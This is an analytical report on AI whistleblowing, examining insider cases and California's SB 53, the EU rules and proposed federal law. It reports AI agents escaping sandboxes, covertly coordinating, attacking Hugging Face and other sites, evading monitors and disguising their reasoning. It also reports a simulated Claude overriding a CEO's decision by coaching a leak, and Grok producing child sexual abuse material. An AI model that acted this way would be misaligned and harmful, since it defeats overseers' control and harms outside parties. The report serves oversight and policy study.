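The cases about company conduct include OpenAI's slow progress on its Stargate data centres, its subpoenas to nonprofit critics and a custom version of ChatGPT that its security team used to trace leaks. In one case, which is almost the reverse of a capability surprise, Meta engineers said the company's largest Llama 4 model was not ready and that Meta had submitted a specially tuned version to benchmarks instead of the public one.

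Of the seven cases about an AI system, only three concern something a generative model could produce. In one, Shane Jones reported that Microsoft's Copilot Designer could make violent and sexualised images. He raised this first inside the company, then with the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate, and Microsoft updated some safety features. Of the named cases, this comes closest to an employee discovering a capability himself, though it is unclear whether Microsoft's testers had already seen such images.

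The two xAI cases are more serious. More than 30 current and former annotation workers, who review and label data for the company, described users asking Grok for sexual material involving children. Grok sometimes produced it, and the workers saw this during their daily work.

The industry already knew of this danger, since other companies made 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 to NCMEC, the US centre that collects reports of child sexual abuse material. xAI made none that year, which was the more important revelation, although the workers' accounts appeared in September 2025 and may describe a later period. Former employees later said that safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the company's tools could enable such abuse. If so, xAI's own staff had predicted the danger.

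AIWI's collection has weaknesses as evidence. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side, and its summary counts six anonymous cases at OpenAI and five at xAI, while its list contains seven and six. More importantly, a collection of whistleblower cases omits discoveries that companies handled well. At Anthropic, for example, engineers without security training got working attacks from Mythos Preview overnight, but they had no need to blow the whistle because the company was already studying the ability. The 22 cases therefore show only what insiders felt they had to take outside the company, which is a small part of what insiders notice.

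### Less time for testers

One of the conduct cases is relevant to how companies find dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing of its flagship models from months to days. The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the testing, including one who had tested the model o3.

According to AIWI, testers said they had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into a test that had once lasted six months. They also said OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models instead of the versions it released. METR, which had tested models for OpenAI, corroborated the account.

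The insiders therefore reported that testers had found some capabilities because they had enough time, and that later testers would have much less. They did not report a capability that testers had missed.

The detection formula gives a rough estimate of how much the change could reduce the chance of finding a capability of this kind. Suppose that testers take two months on average to find one, and that their chance of finding it stays the same from day to day. They then have a 95% chance of finding it in six months and an 11% chance in one week. The real reduction may be smaller, since detection depends on the number of useful trials, and a company can fit more of them into a week by automating its tests. But automation mostly speeds up the search for capabilities that somebody has already thought of, so it cannot save much time for an expert who needs two months to realise what to look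 for.

### The testers' hunch about GPT-4o

Testers can also be right without being able to prove it, as happened with the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. The update did not give the model a dangerous new capability, but the case shows how a company can overrule an early warning.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed before release that something about the update was off. According to OpenAI, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, or excessive flattery, for some time, but no tester explicitly named it as a problem with the update. Some were more worried about the model's tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release specifically measured sycophancy.

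OpenAI had favourable results, partly from A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. ISPR's *Perils of presence* quotes OpenAI's description of choosing whether to hold back the update despite these results, and the company released it. Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake of the launch was that OpenAI trusted automated tests and A/B tests over the testers' impressions.

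The A/B tests may have been misleading. They indicated that users liked the new version, but people often enjoy flattery, so the model's flattery could have raised its score. Testing more users would not have corrected this, because the tests measured the wrong thing.

Like OpenAI's testers, Logan Graham's team at Anthropic started with an impression that its model, Mythos Preview, was unusual, but Anthropic could measure this by repeating its Firefox experiment. OpenAI's testers had no comparable experiment, so they had only a feeling to weigh against data.

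Testers' hunches can be wrong, so a company should not always trust them. In the sandbagging game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, the blue team at first suspected all three benign models of hiding their abilities. OpenAI has not published how often its testers' vague concerns turn out to be mistaken. A company that halted a release over every such concern might never release anything. A reasonable middle course would have been to delay the update for a few days, ask the testers for examples and write a quick test based on them. Users recognised the problem within days, so experts with a clear question could probably have done so too.

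OpenAI's managers heard about the testers' hunch before release, but nobody had worked out what it meant, so it was closer to a missed signal than to a disputed finding. The testers could not have reported it to a regulator in any useful form.

### Open letters and resignations

Open letters have involved far more employees than whistleblowing has, but they contain even less about specific capabilities.

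In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked for OpenAI and two for Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names, according to TIME. The letter warned of dangers ranging from inequality and misinformation to losing control of AI systems. It noted that AI companies and governments had already acknowledged these risks, so it was not reporting a discovery.

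Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories offered few details. In an accompanying New York Times article, the only specific complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. A Wall Street Journal article of March 2025, one of AIWI's anonymous cases, lends the complaint some support. It reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety committee, which may be the same episode. The complaint was about a skipped procedure, not about anything GPT-4 was found to be able to do.

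Platformer suggests confidentiality agreements as one possible reason the signatories left out details. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* reports that Kokotajlo put about $2 million of OpenAI shares, 85% of his family's net worth, at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Someone who signed would have had a strong reason to keep quiet. The lack of a reported capability is therefore only weak evidence that the signatories didn't know of one.

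Two years later, employees could raise the alarm with their employers' support. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of 28 July 2026, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down automated AI development if necessary. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

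That statement concerns a dangerous capability, since companies count the automation of AI research as one. But according to the statement, the companies themselves believe they could be close to achieving it. The letter is good evidence of how widely insiders share the concern, but it provides no evidence that employees had noticed something their leaders had missed.

Other protests have been about companies' conduct. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that in early 2026 nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned that October and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. Deccan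 Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company "has thrived by trial and error". A company that learns this way will discover some dangers only when they happen, but Robinson was criticising the method and did not report a new danger.

A survey of employees could show how common unreported discoveries are, but no published survey appears to have asked what staff noticed and when. The closest is a March 2024 report for the US government. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes a co-author as saying that the level of concern among workers was "difficult to overstate". This describes how worried the workers were, but they may have been worried about dangers they had only read about.

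### Warnings inside OpenAI before the break-in

The most specific insider account of 2026 appeared two months after the Hugging Face break-in, in a New York Times story republished as Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). It reports that two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures as a result. The Straits Times (2026) version of the story adds that OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues.

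These emails make OpenAI's executives look worse than the company's own account does. In that account, leaders didn't know a crucial fact, that the agents had a message board. The emails suggest that executives had at least heard about the weakness that prevented them from learning this, and had put the schedule first over employees' objections.

However, in the reported warning, employees raised concerns about monitoring but did not predict the surprising part of the incident, that hundreds of isolated agents would organise themselves and attack another company. These employees may not have belonged to the team that saw agents online in late May, and a warning given "months before" the incident could easily have come before that observation.

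The emails suggest that ordinary employees can help with capabilities nobody has seen yet. An employee who does not know what a model can do may still know that nobody is reading its transcripts, or that the testers have only a few days. Employees can raise these problems before anyone has seen the danger, but their warnings are easy to dismiss because they cannot point to any harm.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

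*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Those steps included escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites, creating message boards and trying to get past monitors. Sources gave Axios this number in September 2026, and it was much larger than any number a company had published.

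The number alone doesn't show that the companies had found many new abilities. It includes failed attempts, and some attempts came from exercises in which staff deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. Most caused no known real-world harm.

One would also expect a large total given the number of tests. The sources said that companies run hundreds of thousands or more. The UK AI Security Institute found attempted cheating in roughly 8% to 14% of its hacking runs. At a rate of 10%, 300,000 runs would produce 30,000 incidents. The rate is presumably much lower in tests where cheating is less tempting, but the total could also include many records of a single event. For example, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and Mills does not say whether the companies would count this as one incident or 700.

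The incidents came to light through internal assessments, company investigations and the work of outside researchers. Most of the behaviours on the list were already public when the insiders revealed how many incidents there were. The number is still valuable, because a government that knows of five incidents may treat them as accidents, while tens of thousands suggest a general problem.

Insiders did not always expose the individual incidents either. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, points to later attacks by OpenAI's agents on a German-language wiki, an Australian government health site and US government websites. OpenAI kept at least one such incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it, and refused to tell members of Congress about others when they asked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,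 responded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked.

A delay of a few weeks could mean that staff were still establishing the facts. Refusing to answer a direct question from Congress is harder to explain that way, and is better evidence of suppression than anything OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in. But by the time it refused, the public knew that OpenAI's agents could escape and attack outsiders, so the company was withholding further examples of a known danger. Koch and the other two authors help AI whistleblowers, which gives them an interest in presenting the company's silence as deliberate.

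### Three dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been a point of contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he was told he was dismissed for communicating with METR, which he said was his job.

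OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this, and neither side has published enough to settle the matter. According to Koch, Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of a company IT error and had reported it within minutes. Balesni, who was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

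None of the three researchers claimed to be revealing a hidden capability. Their dismissal matters because outside evaluators depend on employees to explain the evidence. METR's investigators could read thousands of transcripts, but had to ask staff how OpenAI had set up the tests. The three researchers fear that their colleagues will now be less willing to speak freely. If they are right, this may first affect routine conversations that aren't considered whistleblowing, such as an engineer telling a visiting evaluator which log file to open.

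### Models that staff do not want to release

The clearest current example of a possible disputed finding is Mills (2026), *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026. More than two dozen sources described debates at Anthropic and OpenAI about unreleased models. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. The sources said that the models had become very difficult to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

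This account comes closer than the others to describing a capability surprise, since recent breakthroughs had "shocked" researchers at both companies. But there is no sign that ordinary staff saw the breakthroughs before the testers or the executives did. Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders have warned publicly about the same trends. Employees and executives seem to have much the same evidence but to disagree about what to do. Several employees feared that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were and would put profits first.

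The companies' replies are consistent with both readings. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

It is hard to tell how widespread the employees' view is. Two dozen people are a small part of the thousands who work at the two companies, and the most worried have the most reason to talk to a reporter, though they may also know more than their colleagues. Without a count of how many staff with access to the same models disagree, "many" could mean most of the safety researchers or a small minority of the company.

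### Whistleblowers in other industries

AI companies have existed for too short a time to provide many cases, so researchers have also studied whistleblowers in other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries, with cases dating from 1978 to 2020. Beri and Baker spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each one.

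| Feature of the cases | Share or figure |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower worked for the organisation | At least 90% |
| Knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing | At least 90% |
| Wrongdoing was continuing, not a single event | 80% |
| Median duration, where known | About 3 years |
| First report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing | At least 67% |
| First report went to someone outside the organisation | 50% |
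| Last report went to someone outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57% to 67% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43% to 57% |

The ranges reflect missing information. Beri and Baker confirmed retaliation in 17 of the 30 cases (57%) and could not rule it out in three more. If all three involved retaliation, the share would be 67%. With only 30 cases, chance adds further uncertainty.

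These whistleblowers mostly knew what they had found, but the sample cannot show whether insiders generally understand the dangers around them, because it contains only people who reported something. Suppose that 1,000 employees see signs of a danger, 20 of them understand it and one of those 20 reports it. The only whistleblower understood the danger, but 98% of the witnesses did not. The 90% figure likewise describes only people who reported. For capability surprises, the relevant figure is the share of all witnesses who understand the danger, which is 2% in this example.

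The sample also contains only successful reports, since cases in which nobody listened or the witnesses stayed silent rarely make it onto a public list. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, along with a bias towards famous cases that probably explains why only 13% of their whistleblowers sought anonymity. The retaliation figure could be too high, because a dismissal makes a better news story and famous cases may therefore involve more retaliation than usual. It could also be too low, because people who expect severe retaliation may never report.

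Employees look less dominant in studies that start from frauds rather than from whistleblowers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the US Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Journalists, industry-specific regulators and others revealed the rest.

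The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in its 2024 global study that tips exposed 43% of frauds, far more than any other method. About half of those tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed a little over a fifth of the frauds. That is close to Dyck, Morse and Zingales's figure, although they studied companies that deceive investors and the association mostly studies people who steal from their employers.

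Employees are therefore the largest single source of discoveries in both studies, though most frauds are discovered in other ways. Neither study can count undiscovered frauds. If insiders are especially good at exposing frauds that would otherwise stay secret, these shares understate their importance.

Checking tips also takes a lot of staff time. Beri and Baker cite Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that the agency received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers in its 2024 financial year. That is roughly one award for every 530 tips, although awards often concern tips from earlier years. By one estimate, the programme has only 30 to 50 staff, or one for every 500 to 830 tips. An AI regulator would face the same problem, and its staff might also have to test a model to find out whether a tip was true.

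### Why a fraud is easier to report than a surprise

At least one person knows about a fraud from the first day, because someone has to intend it, and a large fraud usually needs several people to keep the false records. Exposing it therefore depends on someone passing on what people inside the company already know. When a model has an unexpected capability, there may be nobody who knows about it yet.

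The detection formula can be adapted to reporting. If k people know about a danger and each independently has a chance r of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − r)^k. With invented numbers, if ten people know about a fraud and each has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of a report is 40% in the first year and 79% over three years. But if nobody has noticed a capability, k is zero, so the chance of a report is zero however willing employees are to speak up.

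Time also matters. The typical wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's sample lasted about three years, long enough for a witness to collect documents, go to a manager and then go to somebody else. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview six weeks after the model's first internal use, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about 46 days after a team first saw them online. With the same invented numbers, ten people who knew of a danger would have only about a 6% chance of producing a report within six weeks. They might act faster if they thought the danger was urgent, but they would first have to be sure of it.

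Fraud also breaks an existing rule, so an accountant who finds invented sales knows that they are illegal. An engineer who sees a model solve a harder problem than expected has to decide whether this is dangerous and whether the evaluation team already knows. The engineer also has to decide whether anyone has done anything wrong, and often nobody has.

Safety violations, which make up 20% of Beri and Baker's cases, are a better comparison than fraud. Their sample includes David Lochridge, who warned his employer, OceanGate, that its submersible might not be safe. Managers rejected his concerns, and the vessel imploded in 2023, killing five people. His warning could fail without anyone at OceanGate wanting an accident. But Lochridge had an advantage over someone faced with an unexpected ability in an AI model, because engineers had been testing pressure hulls for decades and he could point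 to established ways of checking whether this one would hold.

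## When whistleblowing helps: surprises, missed signals and suppressed findings

The comparison with fraud gives sceptics an argument against relying on whistleblowers to reveal capability surprises. It has three premises:

1. Whistleblowing passes on knowledge that an insider already has.
2. In a capability surprise, no insider has that knowledge.
3. Protecting whistleblowers helps only when somebody blows the whistle.

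Protecting whistleblowers therefore does not help with capability surprises. The argument fails without the third premise, because a law can also change what a company does when nobody reports anything.

### Where the premises hold

The first premise is almost true by definition. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the AI law think tank LawAI, describes such laws as "essentially an information-gathering authority". But insiders can report something without having full knowledge of it. An engineer may hand over a log she cannot interpret, or complain about weak monitoring, as two OpenAI employees did months before the Hugging Face break-in.

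The second premise is true of an unseen capability. It is false of a suppressed finding, because decision-makers by definition understand it, and of a disputed finding, because some of the staff already believe the danger is serious. It is partly true of a missed signal, because somebody has the evidence but may not understand it.

The argument therefore depends on how long a surprise stays unseen. The message board that OpenAI's agents built went unseen for about two weeks and was then a missed signal for the 46 days until the break-in. The January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 went unseen for seven months. The sceptic is right about those months, because no legal protection could have led anyone to report a break-in that nobody had seen.

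### When the surprise lasts only hours

Anthropic's testers recognised Mythos Preview's hacking ability within hours of getting the model, and the public learned of it about six weeks later. People inside the company could have reported it for nearly all of that time, but they had no need to because Anthropic published the finding itself. If executives had decided to hide it, the testers would have known and could have reported it, much as an accountant can report a fraud.

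Whistleblower protection helps against concealment rather than surprise. But any unexpected capability can be concealed once someone understands it, and while it stays concealed, the public is no safer after six weeks than in the first hour.

A more serious problem is that whistleblowing is slow. OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, but under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, an authority that receives a report has three months to tell the sender how it is responding, or six in justified cases. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to give monthly updates to employees who use their internal reporting channels, and a lawsuit over retaliation can take years.

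Slow courts matter less if the law gives employees enough confidence to report a danger immediately. SB 53 lets employees ask a court for a temporary order against retaliation, and the court must consider whether the retaliation would deter their colleagues from speaking up. But whoever receives the report must also be able to act on it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change anything. A test could therefore continue all weekend even if an employee called the attorney general's hotline within an hour of seeing a danger.

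### Carrying a missed signal past a manager

Suppose an engineer sees agents leaving notes for one another, and her manager tells her it is harmless. A protected channel lets her send the evidence to someone with more expertise without the manager's consent. She doesn't have to understand the evidence herself, as long as the recipient does.

A drawback of whistleblowing is false alarms. Suppose staff notice 1,000 unusual events in a year, two of which are signs of real danger, and they report one of those two and a tenth of the rest. Their reports would then contain one real warning and about 100 false alarms. A reviewer with access to the company's logs who needs two hours per report could check them all in about five weeks. If a regulator has to request records and test the model, and each report takes one person a month, the same work would take that person more than eight years.

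An internal channel therefore suits missed signals if its staff can read the logs and the threshold for using it is low. SB 53 sets a high threshold, letting employees use its anonymous internal channel if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the law or that its activities present a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who only finds the agents' notes strange meets neither condition. LawAI adds that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if only a few employees may use the channel, and that the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try.

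Reporting outside the company also risks leaks. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, companies could obtain their rivals' secrets by hiring away the right employees. Public reports could also spread dangerous details.

US law mostly protects confidential reports, not public ones. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53 keeps employees' reports out of public records and does not explicitly protect disclosure to the press, even when danger is imminent. These limits make leaks less likely, but if the official does nothing, the employee has no protected way to warn anyone else.

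An employee may also go over her managers' heads about a decision that they had the right to make. Claude did this in a simulation that Anthropic published in July 2026. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026), researchers placed Claude Opus 4.5 in a fictional Anthropic safety team, where it found conflicting results in a safety test of a forthcoming model. It took them to a fictional version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and would proceed. Claude told him it respected the decision. It then tried to alert outside researchers, and when that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and coached her on how to leak it.

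The researchers built the scenario to suggest a cover-up and told Claude to "do the right thing, even when it's hard", so the result is a poor guide to how often Claude would do this in a real office. But the fictional chief executive had seen the evidence and may equally have rejected it out of sincere disagreement. An employee who relied on Claude's account might, in good faith, report a cover-up that had not happened. SB 53 does not specify whether an AI's account is enough to give her "reasonable cause" for her belief.

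### Fear of exposure

Whistleblower protection can also prevent suppression even if no one uses it, which contradicts the third premise. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and any employee may report a violation. An executive who wants to cut a result from a system card therefore has to consider that anyone who worked on the test could report it.

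Suppose 20 people know about a finding, and protection raises each person's chance of reporting it within a year from 1% to 5%. By the reporting formula from the comparison with fraud, the chance that at least one of them reports it would rise from 18% to 64%. Many executives would accept an 18% risk but not a 64% one.

However, executives can respond to whistleblower protection by telling fewer people about a finding. If only three employees know, the chance of a report is 14% even with protection, which is lower than for 20 people without it. Telling fewer people also makes missed signals more likely, because fewer people can recognise what the evidence means. Executives could also avoid running tests whose results they might have to hide. Protection is therefore more useful when combined with a duty to test and rules about who must see the results.

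Penalties also affect the calculation. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a false statement about catastrophic risk faces a fine of up to $1 million. According to LawAI, the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $10,000 every ten and a half minutes. An employee can also sue for damages, which may worry the company more than the fine.

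Retaliation is hard to prove because a company can usually give another reason for a dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

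SB 53 makes such cases easier to bring. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But this rule probably wouldn't have helped the OpenAI executive, because child safety falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

### What California's law covers

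California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, treats two kinds of report differently (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Under California's older, more general whistleblower statute, any employee may report a violation of the law. SB 53 created new violations, including making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a serious incident, and a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Employees can therefore safely report much more than before.

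Reporting a danger that breaks no law is harder. SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Courts may have to decide whether this includes anyone who works on information security, because such incidents include the theft of a model's weights, or only the staff who deal with catastrophic risks.

The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only three kinds of conduct count:

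- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

LawAI notes that this leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs, however large. The definition therefore excludes much of what alarmed people about Mythos Preview. An Anthropic tester who wanted to warn the state that criminals could use the model to attack hospitals would have had to base her report on a violation of law, or on the danger of the model attacking without human oversight.

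Contractors have no protection under either part of the law, unless a court decides that a long-term contractor is really an employee. An earlier draft covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. This gap is large because companies often hire outsiders for safety testing. Someone at Irregular, the testing company involved in the Anthropic and Meta incidents, might have noticed that an exercise was connected to the internet, but SB 53 would not have protected her from losing the contract for reporting it.

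A whistleblower who is wrong is still protected from retaliation if she had "reasonable cause to believe" what she reported. Covered employees can use the internal channel in good faith, but if the company identifies one of them and a court finds her belief unreasonable, she may have no claim for retaliation.

California may soon add to these rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to draft further safety rules, including a "kill switch" requirement he had vetoed in 2024. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

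### The European and proposed federal rules

In the European Union, the AI Act has extended the Whistleblower Directive since 2 August 2026 to protect people who report breaches of the Act. The protection covers contractors, subcontractors' staff, volunteers and former workers as well as employees, whatever their job. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it. They may report to the company or directly to an authority. In some cases they may go public, for example if the authority fails to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

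The Directive protects reports of breaches, not reports of danger as such. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee can often describe a neglected danger as a breach. This is harder if the company never releases the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not reach the research model that did most of the damage. A dismissed employee in San Francisco would probably also struggle to enforce European protections against an American employer.

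The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill the main gap in California's law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both proposals were still before Congress in August 2026. They would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read this standard as requiring a catastrophe, so it is much easier to meet than SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. They add that the amendment extends protection to contractors.

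| Law or proposal | Worried engineer outside the safety team | Contractor | Reasonable belief that proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and California's general law | Protected for reporting violations; probably not for reporting a danger alone | Not protected | Protected |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Protected for reporting suspected breaches | Protected | Protected |
| Federal proposals (not law in August 2026) | Would be protected for reporting a danger alone | Would be protected under the amendment | Would be protected |

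All three protect people who report a reasonable but mistaken concern. They differ much more on who can report and whether they can report a danger that breaks no rule. Those differences matter most when a new capability appears that no rule mentions.

### OpenAI's team in late May 2026

It is unclear whether the members of the OpenAI team that noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May were covered employees under SB 53, because OpenAI has not identified the team. Security or safety staff probably were covered, but researchers who only ran training experiments may not have been.

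To report a danger, the team would have had to connect what it saw to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The agents had evaded their developer's control, one of the three kinds of conduct in the law, but agents at that stage were mostly looking for files they needed for ordinary tasks. Even the July break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, so someone who predicted it exactly in May might still not have met the threshold.

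The team might have had a better case for reporting a violation. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers the risk of models getting around oversight during internal use. If OpenAI promised isolation or monitoring in its framework and the team knew it was missing, any employee could have reported this. Whether it was a violation would depend on the framework's wording.

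OpenAI also later found that on 26 May agents had used publicly exposed access keys belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository and a small program for relaying web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, and does not say whether the team knew about it. If the team knew, it might have had reasonable cause to suspect unauthorised access to another company's systems. It is unsettled who breaks the law when an AI agent gains such access without instructions.

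SB 53 would have protected covered employees who took a qualifying report to a manager, a covered colleague with authority to investigate, the attorney general or a federal authority, which plausibly includes CAISI. It would not have protected them for warning Hugging Face, the company at risk. In Europe, the Directive did not yet apply to the AI Act. The federal proposals would have suited the case best if they had been law, since agents that break out of their sandboxes and use strangers' accounts could reasonably be seen as a substantial and specific danger.

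The company might not have restarted its hacking tests on 7 July if someone had reported the message board internally to the leaders who handled the takeover of Artifactory.

An early response might also have changed the model. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. Closing the message board and the route to the internet in late May could have stopped the model from learning some of the habits it later used against Hugging Face.

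A report to the attorney general would probably have achieved less. The office would have had 46 days to understand an unfamiliar technical problem, and no clear power to halt the tests. SB 53's internal channel might have been slow too. A report on 27 May would have entitled the sender to a first update in late June, and the company could have waited up to three months to share it with its directors, by which time the break-in was over.

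There is no evidence that fear of retaliation kept the team quiet. For a report to have worked, somebody had to understand the danger, report it and persuade the company to act. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chances of these steps were 20%, 60% and 50%. The overall chance of success would be 6%. Legal protection that raised the chance of reporting to 90% would bring the total to 9%, while better training or expert review that raised the chance of understanding to 60% would bring it to 18%. OpenAI's account suggests that understanding the danger was the less likely of these two steps.

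The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring are a better fit for whistleblower protection, because they had already understood the problem and raised it without success. If OpenAI's published framework promised the monitoring they thought was missing, SB 53 gave them a protected way to report the matter to the attorney general.

### Incident reports, audits and inspections

Other kinds of oversight depend less on one employee's courage. The table compares how much each could do in the four states.

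| State | Whistleblower protection | Mandatory incident reports | Outside audits | Inspections with legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen capability | Little, except through warnings about poor testing | Nothing until someone discovers it | Can find it with new tests | Little, unless inspectors test the model |
| Missed signal | Helps if a report reaches an expert | Helps if the duty includes near misses | Can find it in the records | Can find it, but often after the harm |
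| Disputed finding | Gives dissenting staff a hearing | Depends on the company's own judgement | Provides a second opinion | Can compare both sides' documents |
| Suppressed finding | Can expose it directly | The company may break this rule too | Weak if the company chooses the records | Strong, especially after a tip |

Mandatory incident reporting makes the company responsible for reporting, so no employee has to risk a career. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the late-May observation had counted as a critical safety incident, the report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the break-in.

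It almost certainly did not count, since even the break-in did not qualify. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

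The exclusion for safety evaluations in California's AI law covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior". According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is excluded. But the exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive the company. Snow also spoke 16 days before the public learned that some agents had disguised their actions. The state could still reasonably conclude that this deception was too minor to raise the risk of a catastrophe.

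A rule that covered near misses, such as any unauthorised internet access by an agent, would have included the May observation. It would also have produced many more reports, and someone at the state would have had to pick out the important ones.

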